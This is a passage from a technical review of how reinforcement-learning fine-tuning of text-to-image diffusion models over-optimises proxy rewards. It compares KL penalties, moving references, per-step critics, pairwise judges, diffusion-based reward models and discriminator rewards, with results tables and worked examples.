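| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

A longer run might have closed some of these gaps, since a penalty also slows training.

### The early experiments

Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward with and without the penalty and scored 50 images from each model. With the penalty, DPOK achieved high ImageReward and aesthetic scores. Without it, the model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. In supervised tuning, the KL-O penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward, which they attribute to supervised tuning's fixed set of images.

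Their other experiments all used the penalty. They tuned a separate model for each of four prompts, testing colour, composition, counting and location, with 20,000 images per prompt. DPOK achieved higher ImageReward scores than supervised tuning, and eight human raters preferred its images for both quality and match with the prompt. When they trained on 104 MS-COCO captions, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 DrawBench prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. The aesthetic score, which was held out from training, showed no over-optimisation. But there was no unpenalised run for comparison, so the penalty may have prevented it or training may have been too short to cause it.

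DPOK could still change the model a lot where the original was clearly wrong. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After tuning, it drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Such a large change is unsurprising, because with a β of only 0.001 the penalty does very little to keep the optimum close to the original model. DPOK's models probably stopped far short of that optimum, so the length of training may have restrained them as much as the penalty did.

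Black and colleagues trained DDPO on the same four prompts without a KL penalty. After 20,000 reward evaluations, it scored higher than DPOK's published results on every prompt, but its aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" fell within 25,000 evaluations.

This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because Black and colleagues trained one model on all four prompts, used their own hyperparameters, and took DPOK's scores from a single point in its training. Their unpenalised model made good images while Fan and colleagues' made over-saturated rabbits, so other settings evidently matter too.

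He and colleagues' comparison is larger and better controlled. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation, and changed only the penalty:

| Training task | β | Training score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (objects) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, 600 steps | 0 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
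| Text, 600 steps | 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Object checks, 2,000 steps | 0 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Object checks, 2,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

With the penalty, both held-out quality scores rose slightly above the original model's and diversity hardly changed. However, the penalised models had learned less of the training task, so they may have looked better only because they were at an earlier stage of optimisation.

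### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached comparable rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays reward hacking. They report this as an observation, without giving the values of β or any measurements. Black and colleagues left the penalty out and chose their checkpoints by hand, citing a similar suggestion by Gao and colleagues that KL penalties may be equivalent in practice to early stopping.

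The two are equivalent in the earlier Gaussian example with a linear reward, where stopping early gives the same model as a stronger penalty. With more than one feature, they can differ. Suppose that the reference model's images have two independent features, both with mean 0. Feature x has variance 1. Feature y has variance 0.01, so it hardly varies, like the number of fingers on a hand. The proxy reward is x + y. Ordinary gradient ascent raises both means at the same rate, whereas the penalty makes it much more costly to change y:

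| Model | Mean of x | Mean of y | Proxy reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, stopped early | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50.5 |
| Optimum with KL penalty | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.98 |

At the same proxy reward, y has moved by ten of its standard deviations with early stopping but by only 0.2 with the penalty. A penalty can therefore protect features that the reference model gets right almost every time. An optimiser that rescaled each update by the reference model's variances would follow the penalised path even without a penalty, so whether the penalty helps also depends on the training method.

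Experiments by He and colleagues with another method, DiffusionNFT, come close to a real test of whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation. DiffusionNFT adjusts a flow model's velocity without computing the probabilities of denoising steps. The experiments used GenEval as the reward.

| Model | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
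| Original | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the penalised model's GenEval score rose and all the other scores in the table fell, so the penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. On this evidence, though, it does more than delay the damage. The penalised model's HPSv3 score was still 10.04 when its GenEval score reached 0.90, compared with 5.66 for the unpenalised model at 0.94. If the penalty had only slowed training, the unpenalised model would have had to lose more than four points of HPSv3 while its GenEval score rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The paper reports no earlier checkpoint for the unpenalised model, so such a drop is possible, but it would be very sudden.

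### Adding more rewards

Liang and colleagues try to prevent over-optimisation by training on several rewards at once, so that the model can't score well by sacrificing everything that one reward leaves out. Their method uses a critic, a copy of the diffusion model with a small extra output, to predict the final reward from a noisy image. The advantage of a step is the finished image's reward minus the critic's prediction, so it differs from step to step.

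When there are several rewards, the critic has a separate output for each because their scales differ. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, separate outputs gave a GenEval score of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for a single shared output.

The main test gave equal weight to CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1 and GenEval. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 300 rounds, without classifier-free guidance:

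| Score | Original model | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| GenEval | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

All three scores were training rewards, so the table shows what was lost by combining them but not whether hacking decreased. The evidence that it decreased is visual. Adding HPS restored the backgrounds that training on GenEval alone tended to remove, while keeping the requested objects. Liang and colleagues say that combining rewards delays hacking and makes it less severe, but they still recommend stopping early because shortcuts can come to dominate in a long enough run.

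The drawback was greater when He and colleagues gave text accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the aesthetic score and ImageReward 0.1 each. Text accuracy rose much more slowly in this weighted run than with their own method, even though the weighted run had no KL penalty.

### Protecting diversity by changing how the model trains

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) try to improve the balance between reward and variety without relying on a KL term. Their method first trains on only five of the 20 denoising steps, then gradually adds the rest. It also splits each trajectory into four branches after the fifth step. At steps 8, 12 and 16, it predicts the clean image from each branch, scores the predictions, and resamples the branches so that high-scoring ones are copied and low-scoring ones are dropped.

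The argument for training on only a few steps is that the other steps keep the reference model's behaviour. This can't be exactly true, because all the steps share the same weights, but measurements support it. Neupane and colleagues computed how much sampling shrinks the space of starting noise. The more it shrinks, the more starting points lead to similar images. The logarithm of the change in volume was −27,568 after training on all the steps and −25,963 after training on a few, with a standard error of 437 on the difference. Averaged over the 16,384 numbers in the compressed image, the difference is about 10% more shrinkage per number after training on all the steps.

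KL penalties were also tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with CLIP similarity as the reward. "Rare success" is the share of images that pass a fixed reward threshold on prompts where the original model does poorly.

| Model | Reward | Diversity | Rare success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3565 | 1.3067 | – |
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 | 28% |
| B²-DiffuRL with KL | 0.3646 | 1.2784 | 28% |
| iADD with KL | 0.3800 | 1.3002 | 56% |

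iADD branches trajectories, as does the earlier B²-DiffuRL, but B²-DiffuRL concentrates on late steps. Neupane and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty makes training more stable and reduces reward hacking, but that iADD does better without one. In a separate table for prompts about animals doing human activities, iADD without the penalty has a reward of 0.3830, a diversity of 1.3035 and a rare success rate of 78%.

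These results are weak evidence about the penalty. The table doesn't include the same methods without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty helped. The stated procedure was to measure diversity at a reward of 0.38 and reward at a diversity of 1.285. Under that procedure, DPOK would have rewards of both 0.38 and 0.358 at almost the same diversity, which is hard to explain. The diversity measure is a version of the Inception Score, which mixes variety with image quality, and scores differ by only about 0.03 across the table.

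Matching the reward doesn't guarantee equal quality either. Neupane and colleagues note that, for the prompt "chicken playing chess", CLIP may give a high score to an image of cooked chicken beside a chessboard. In their human study, 40 raters chose iADD's images more often than those of DDPO or B²-DiffuRL, but the study did not include a KL-penalised model. Reaching the same reward took 7.4 GPU-hours with iADD and 2.6 with DDPO.

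### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, starts from the idea that the penalty is needed only where the proxy reward is wrong. Since nobody knows the true reward during training, it uses disagreement with other reward models as a warning sign. Each round works as follows:

1. Generate a group of 24 images for each prompt and score them with the proxy reward, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.
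2. For each reward, compute the share of other images that each image beats. Subtract the average of the two auxiliary shares from the proxy's share. An image that beats 95% of the others on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other scores gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.
3. Apply the KL penalty, with β = 0.04, only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest values.
4. Multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3. Negative advantages stay the same.
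5. Replace the reference model with the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates without a replacement.

The auxiliary rewards only decide which images to penalise, so the model is never trained to raise them. The fourth rule gives no credit to exact duplicates, however good they are, and it ignores images with negative advantages, so a model can't gain by making strange but bad images. Typical distances between images are about 0.2, so the published formula shrinks most positive advantages to a fifth or less. Unless the code rescales the distances, training then mainly moves the model away from bad images.

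GARDO also adjusts the 10% share during training by tracking the average value from step 2. But in any batch without ties, the average share of images beaten is the same for every reward, so the step 2 average is zero. It changes only when images tie, which mostly happens once many of them get the maximum proxy score.

#### Results

| Training task | Method | Training score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
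|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 600 steps | GARDO without diversity rule | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text, 600 steps | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Object checks, 2,000 steps | GARDO without diversity rule | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Object checks, 2,000 steps | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the training tasks as quickly as GRPO without a penalty and lost far less on the held-out scores. The table omits the aesthetic score and ImageReward because GARDO used them to choose which images to penalise, so they are less independent tests.

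On the object task, GARDO's HPSv3 score still fell below the original model's 9.70, while the ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.01 raised it to 10.17. The model trained with that penalty had reached only 0.81 on GenEval, though, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at equal reward. In the counting test, GARDO matched the unpenalised model's 0.77 on one to nine objects and scored 0.38 against its 0.28 on ten.

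The diversity rule accounts for a large part of the benefit. No experiment separates the effect of the selective penalty from that of the changing reference model, so either could be responsible for the rest.

Penalising selected images also changes the optimum. Suppose, for simplicity, that the set of flagged images is fixed and that M is the highest proxy reward among the unflagged ones. If the unflagged images keep some probability, the optimal probability of a flagged image is

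p(x) = p_ref(x) exp((r̃(x) − M)/β − 1)

A flagged image with reward M is therefore about 37% as likely as it was under the reference model. No penalty applies to the unflagged images, so all their probability goes to the highest-scoring ones. This helps explain why GARDO needs a separate rule for diversity.

### What a moving reference does to the guarantee

With a fixed reference, a longer run can't take the model past the tilted distribution. Replacing the reference removes that limit. If each round reaches its optimum with an ordinary KL penalty, the first gives a distribution proportional to p_ref exp(r̃/β). The second starts from that distribution and multiplies it by exp(r̃/β) again. After n rounds, the result is

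p_n(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(n r̃(x) / β)

This is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty weight of β/n. The vivid-colours example shows the consequences for β = 2:

| Rounds | Equivalent β | Mean vividness | KL from latest reference | KL from original | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 | 8 | −0.25 |
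| 12 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.125 | 18 | −3.25 |

The penalised KL divergence is the same in every round, but the model ends up far worse than the original, whose true reward is −0.25. The earlier limit on the loss of true reward becomes nB²/(8β), so it weakens with every round. The penalty now limits the speed of training, much as clipping does, and the total amount of optimisation depends on when the developer stops.

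GARDO's 2,000-step run would replace the reference model about 20 times or more. If every round had reached its optimum with an ordinary penalty, a β of 0.04 would have acted like 0.002. GARDO meets neither condition, so this is only a rough guide. He and colleagues offer no guarantee for the moving reference, and their evidence for it is the held-out scores. A developer who uses a moving reference should also track the distance from the original model, since the penalty no longer measures it.

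### Anchoring to a guided model

Centered Reward Distillation, a method from March 2026, penalises divergence from the reference model run with classifier-free guidance, and adjusts the strength of the penalty according to the reward. Guidance greatly improves image quality, so a penalty towards the unguided model can pull training towards poor images. Liang and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, while He and colleagues report 0.63 for the same model. Their scoring may differ in other ways, but guidance probably explains much of the gap.

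In principle, the optimum is then the guided model's distribution multiplied by exp(r̃/β). It still favours images that the proxy overrates, and it inherits the guided model's narrower range of images.

A penalty that grows with the reward allows fast learning at first and more restraint later. In the vivid-colours example, let β = 0.1 + 0.2m, where m is the current average proxy reward, and treat β as a constant within each update. Training starts with β = 0.1, which would take the mean to 10 if it stayed fixed. But β rises with m, and the model settles at m = 2 with β = 0.5, where the true reward peaks. Choosing 0.1 and 0.2 to get this result required knowing the true reward. With β = 0.1 + 0.02m, the model would settle at m = 5 and be worse than the original.

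## Can a better reward signal prevent over-optimisation?

A KL penalty limits how far tuning can exploit errors in a proxy reward, but it does not correct them. Several groups have instead changed the reward by scoring each denoising step separately, using a different kind of judge, or learning the reward from real images.

### A critic for every denoising step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, suspected that scoring only the finished image encourages over-optimisation, because it ignores the step-by-step structure of denoising. Their method, TDPO, uses a critic to give each step its own advantage, as Liang and colleagues' later method does. The step taken from x_t receives

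r̃(x_0, c) − R_φ(x_t, c)

where r̃ is the proxy reward and R_φ is the critic's prediction of it from the noisy image. The critic has five layers, sits on top of the reward model's own image encoder, and learns by regression on the final rewards.

TDPO also updates the diffusion model more often than DDPO. In each round of 256 images, the standard DDPO code makes two updates, each covering all 50 denoising steps, while TDPO makes 100, each using many images at a single denoising step.

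TDPO's critic bases its prediction only on x_t, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. On fresh samples, TDPO's average update is therefore the same as DDPO's, apart from scaling, and is less noisy if the critic is accurate. Because the best possible model is the same for both methods, any protection against over-optimisation has to come from the path that training takes.

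#### Resetting the critic's neurons

The full method, TDPO-R, also tries to counter primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning to overfit to early experience. Every ten rounds, it gives new random weights to the critic's active neurons, meaning those with a non-zero average output. Earlier work on reinforcement learning instead recommended resetting dormant neurons, which always output zero, because it treated them as lost capacity.

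Here, resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse. Resetting every neuron also made it worse, though by less, while resetting just the active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons act as a regulariser, and that resetting them removes this effect.

The measurements also fit a simpler explanation. TDPO-R's critic may just be steadily losing working capacity, since neurons that became dormant stayed dormant and resetting the active ones sharply increased the dormant share. Neither explanation makes clear why a cruder baseline should lead to better images.

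#### Tests with other reward models

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 or PickScore, then scored the results with a different reward model. At equal training reward, TDPO and TDPO-R scored higher on this held-out model than DDPO and AlignProp in all three pairings. The advantage remained on eight animals absent from the training prompts. A version of DDPO with 100 updates per round learned faster than standard DDPO but over-optimised more, so frequent updates alone do not explain TDPO's results.

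TDPO-R also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty. This is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, because the published settings don't include β and a different value might have done better.

All four judges were learned reward models, and three build on CLIP. The example images give some further support. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp's images all had the same style, and DDPO produced similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO-R's images were more varied.

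### Three scores per trajectory

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, tune models that generate an image in one to four steps, using the earlier shortcut of scoring a predicted clean image. Such models learn to jump almost directly to the finished image, so their early predictions are unusually accurate.

Their method, SDPO, scores only three predictions per trajectory: the first, the last, and an "anchor", which is the one least similar to those two. It estimates the reward at every other step by a weighted average:

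r̂_t = Σ_j s_tj r̃_j / Σ_j s_tj

Here j runs over the three scored predictions, and s_tj is the cosine similarity between predictions t and j in the model's compressed image space. For example, with rewards of 5, 6 and 7 and similarities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the estimate is 6.05. SDPO then credits each step with its own reward plus the slightly discounted rewards of later steps. It trains by regression on differences between pairs of trajectories, much as PRDP does.

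Scoring three predictions and interpolating the rest worked better than scoring every prediction directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct scores are noisy and that interpolation smooths them. The interpolated aesthetic rewards had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the direct ones, so smoothness seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

SDPO is very effective at raising the training reward. On four unseen prompts with eight sampling steps, it raised the aesthetic score from 5.75 to 8.16, while DDPO reached 6.72. But the evaluation used the same four reward functions as training, so it doesn't test for over-optimisation. A held-out score would have been useful because 8.16 is far above the level at which DDPO and AlignProp lost variety in the TDPO-R experiments. SDPO also measures its log ratios against the previous version of the model rather than the original, so these ratios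 don't limit how far the model drifts from the original overall.

### Different goals at different stages

Yan and colleagues go further and stop using the proxy reward for most of the trajectory. Their August 2026 method, Stage-Guided Per-Step Optimization (SGPO), divides denoising into three stages. It finds the boundaries from the amount of noise left and how quickly the CLIP similarity between the predicted clean image and the prompt is changing.

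- **Early:** the reward is the squared distance from the starting noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. It encourages the model to leave the noisiest region quickly and says nothing about image quality.
- **Middle:** the reward is the proxy reward plus an exploration term. That term is meant to encourage large changes in the predicted image when they improve its match with the prompt, and to discourage them otherwise.
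- **Late:** the reward is minus half the squared distance between the predicted image and the original model's output for the same prompt.

The reasoning is that early steps are too weakly connected to the final score, while late steps can raise it mainly by exaggerating details. The late reward is a penalty for moving away from the original model, so SGPO changes both the reward signal and the regularisation.

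To test it, the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the aesthetic predictor and stopped each method at a score near 6. These are some of the results:

| Model | Aesthetic score (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.92 | 0.280 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.90 | 0.266 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.79 | 0.271 | 0.643 |
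| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.68 | 0.261 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 1.00 | 0.278 | 0.653 |

SGPO came first or second among the tuned models on all 12 measures other than the training reward. TDPO came last on all six measures of fidelity and diversity, which contradicts the earlier evidence in its favour. TDPO's aesthetic score was slightly higher than the others', but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Each group found that its own method worked best, so the settings probably affect the results a lot.

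Not all of the 12 measures are independent of SGPO's training. SGPO uses one of them, CLIP similarity, to adjust the exploration term. Another, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of two sets of images. The researchers give no FID for the original model, which suggests that they used its images as the comparison set. If so, the late-stage reward trains almost directly for a low FID.

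In a separate experiment with PickScore as the reward, the middle stage alone raised the held-out aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.73, and all three stages together raised it to 5.81. Most of that gain therefore came from restricting the proxy reward to the middle steps and adding exploration. The late stage mainly improved the match with the prompt.

When PickScore was the training reward, human raters also preferred SGPO's images to those of the original FLUX and SDXL models, and to those of versions tuned with Flow-GRPO and DDPO. SGPO did not eliminate over-optimisation, however. Quality held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7 and then declined slightly.

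### Why a denser signal can still be wrong

A reward for every step addresses the credit assignment problem, but it usually comes from the same proxy. Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, make the connection explicit. They train a value network V_φ to predict the final reward from a noisy image by minimising

(r̃(x_0, c) − V_φ(x_t, c))²

The best possible prediction is the average final reward of the images that x_t could become. If the proxy equals the true reward r plus an error e, this average is

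E[r(x_0, c) | x_t] + E[e(x_0, c) | x_t]

A perfect value network therefore passes on the proxy's average error along with the true reward.

Better credit assignment can make a diffusion model learn to exploit errors in the reward sooner. Suppose a reward model scores over-saturated images 0.1 too high, and one denoising step raises the chance of over-saturation from 20% to 70%. An accurate value network gives that step 0.05 of undeserved credit. With a single final reward, the same error is harder to learn from because the effects of all the other steps obscure it.

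Some over-optimisation comes from how training uses the reward, not only from errors in the reward itself. Yan and colleagues argue that assigning the final score to every denoising step encourages shortcuts, especially at late steps, where the content is settled and only details can change. Dai and colleagues add that averaging over many possible outcomes prevents a few extreme scores from dominating. Training also normally stops before it reaches the optimum, so two methods with the same objective can produce quite different images at the same reward.

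This reply is convincing for accidental high scores and for flaws that only late steps can exploit. It doesn't help when the reward model consistently scores the wrong thing higher, because averaging preserves a consistent bias. For the same reason, a dense reward can't restore a property that the proxy doesn't measure, such as the background in an object-counting task.

### Comparing images instead of scoring them

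*Pref-GRPO* (2025) tries to stop GRPO from turning tiny score differences into large advantages by replacing absolute scores with pairwise comparisons. A judge picks the better image in each pair from the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Win rates limit the effect of extreme scores, because an image that the judge greatly overrates can do no better than win every comparison. But they also discard the size of the differences between images. If a judge ranks 24 images consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.30, whether the best image is far better than the worst or almost identical to it. If the judge picks at random, the standard deviation is still about 0.10, and dividing by it scales the random differences up to full-sized advantages.

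A biased judge is still a problem. If it always picks the more saturated of two images, the most saturated image in the group gets a win rate of 1. Checking for this kind of hacking requires judges other than the one that supplied the comparisons, preferably human raters.

### A diffusion model as the judge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *DRM* (CVPR 2026) that CLIP and similar encoders capture what an image contains better than how it looks. They reason that a model that can generate good images should represent composition and fine detail better, so they build a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by removing its last three layers and adding a small network that outputs a score.

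The training data are 1.4 million image pairs labelled with human preferences. For each pair, the researchers add noise to both images at a random level and train the model with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the preferred one higher. The trained reward model (DRM) can then score noisy images directly, without first predicting the clean image.

On clean images from the HPSv3 test set, DRM agreed with the human choice 74.0% of the time. Agreement was still 73.0% halfway through the noise schedule, but fell to 65.1% three-quarters of the way through. On clean images, the 7-billion-parameter version of HPSv3 reached 76.9%, and the version closer in size to DRM, which has 2 billion parameters, reached 66.3%. DRM relied heavily on pre-training. In a comparison at lower resolution, it reached 71.9% after one pass through the data, whereas the same network with random starting weights reached 63.0%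 after three.

Their tuning method, Step-GRPO, generates six possible next steps from the same noisy image, scores each with DRM, and normalises the scores within the group. A step's advantage therefore estimates how much better the final image is likely to be after that step than after the alternatives, which is similar to the step's implicit reward. But DRM learned from noised versions of finished images in a dataset, so its score doesn't predict what the current model will produce from that noisy image.

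| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 with GRPO | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM with Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Step-GRPO also needed about 3.5 times less computing time than GRPO. None of the three evaluators is fully independent of DRM, because DRM was trained on data from HPSv3's dataset and parts of PickScore's and ImageReward's. If the people who voted on those images shared a bias, DRM and its evaluators could all have learned it.

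The experiment also provides little evidence about over-optimisation, because every score rose in every run. Tuning on HPSv3 led to a lower HPSv3 score than tuning on DRM, so the HPSv3 run could evidently have raised that score further. A longer run would show whether DRM remains a more reliable reward under heavy optimisation. Testing DRM on Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and defective images would also be useful, since its claimed strength is sensitivity to visual detail.

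### Learning the reward from real images

Beltran-Velez and colleagues avoid human preferences altogether. Their method, Discriminator-Guided RL (June 2026), rewards images for resembling real ones. If q is the distribution of real images, the ideal reward is

r*(x) = log [q(x) / p_ref(x)]

With β = 1, the tilted distribution is p_ref exp(r*) = q, so the optimal model reproduces the real data distribution exactly. The reward r* = log(q / p_ref) is the log density ratio behind the implicit reward, with the real data distribution in place of the tuned model's.

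The ratio is intractable, but a discriminator can estimate it. The researchers train one to distinguish real images from the reference model's samples. The ideal discriminator gives an image the probability D = q/(q + p_ref) of being real, so log[D/(1 − D)] equals r*. They then freeze this reward and tune the model with Adjoint Matching.

A discriminator trained from scratch was 95% accurate on new images but gave the worst tuning results, probably because it relied on artefacts that hardly affect how an image looks. The researchers therefore train only a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a vision network pre-trained without labels. In theory, the tuning target is then the model closest to the reference in KL divergence whose images have the same distribution of features as real images.

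#### What this reward can rule out

If the ratio is accurate and β = 1, the target rules out any distortion that changes the distribution of DINOv2 features. If over-saturated colours or malformed hands affect those features, the optimal model can't produce them more often than they appear in the real data. It also can't collapse onto a few images, because their features would be less varied than those of real images.

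This protection weakens when β is below 1, because the optimum goes past the real data. Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of image 20% of the time:

| Kind of image | Share in real data | Tuned model, β = 1 | Tuned model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect | 2% | 2% | practically 0% |
| A legitimate but less common view | 10% | 10% | 0.0075% |

A small β removes the defect but also almost eliminates the legitimate view. In the experiments, the distance between the generated and real feature distributions was smallest for β between 0.1 and 0.2, where shapes also became sharper. At β = 0.05 the images covered less of the real data's variety, and by β = 0.025 the model had collapsed. Even at β = 0.1, the model collapsed onto high-reward images unless training included an extra penalty that smoothed the discriminator's output. A reward learned from real data can therefore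 still be over-optimised.

The method also can't correct anything that the features don't capture. Tuning with a discriminator that used features from InceptionV3, an image classifier, lowered the Fréchet distance in DINOv2's feature space only from 159 to 151, whereas the DINOv2 discriminator lowered it to 58. The frozen discriminator may also misjudge new kinds of image that appear during tuning, since it learned only from real images and the reference model's samples. Retraining it during tuning could fix this, but would bring back the instability of adversarial training. The reward also can't express a preference that isn't reflected in the data. If the real images include dull photographs, the ideal model will produce dull photographs as often as they appear in the data.

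#### Tests on rewards it never used

The experiments used four models that generate images of ImageNet classes. Without classifier-free guidance, all 16 combinations of model and feature space improved with the best value of β for each case. One model, SiT, improved its FID from 9.38 to 2.62. With guidance, 14 of the 16 combinations improved, and the gains were smaller. The researchers could not reproduce the gains with ordinary flow matching. When they trained a copy of one model this way on more than 50 million samples from its tuned version, the copy still performed worse than the tuned version.

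Tuning also raised the scores of all four models on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a newer aesthetic predictor, none of which was used in training. This is a more independent test than DRM's, because the discriminator learned from no preference data. It still relies on learned scoring models, however. The tuned models also take class labels rather than written prompts, so the test can't show whether the method prevents a text-to-image model from ignoring its prompt.

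The researchers then tuned the models on ImageReward, starting from either the original model or the discriminator-tuned one, and used HPSv2 as the held-out reward. Starting from the discriminator-tuned model gave higher HPSv2 scores for a similar drift in brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. Weakening the KL penalty made images from the original starting point noticeably brighter and whiter, but had much less effect on images from the discriminator-tuned one. Their explanation is that a model that already produces well-formed objects needs less improvement from the preference reward, so it can be tuned with a stronger KL penalty.
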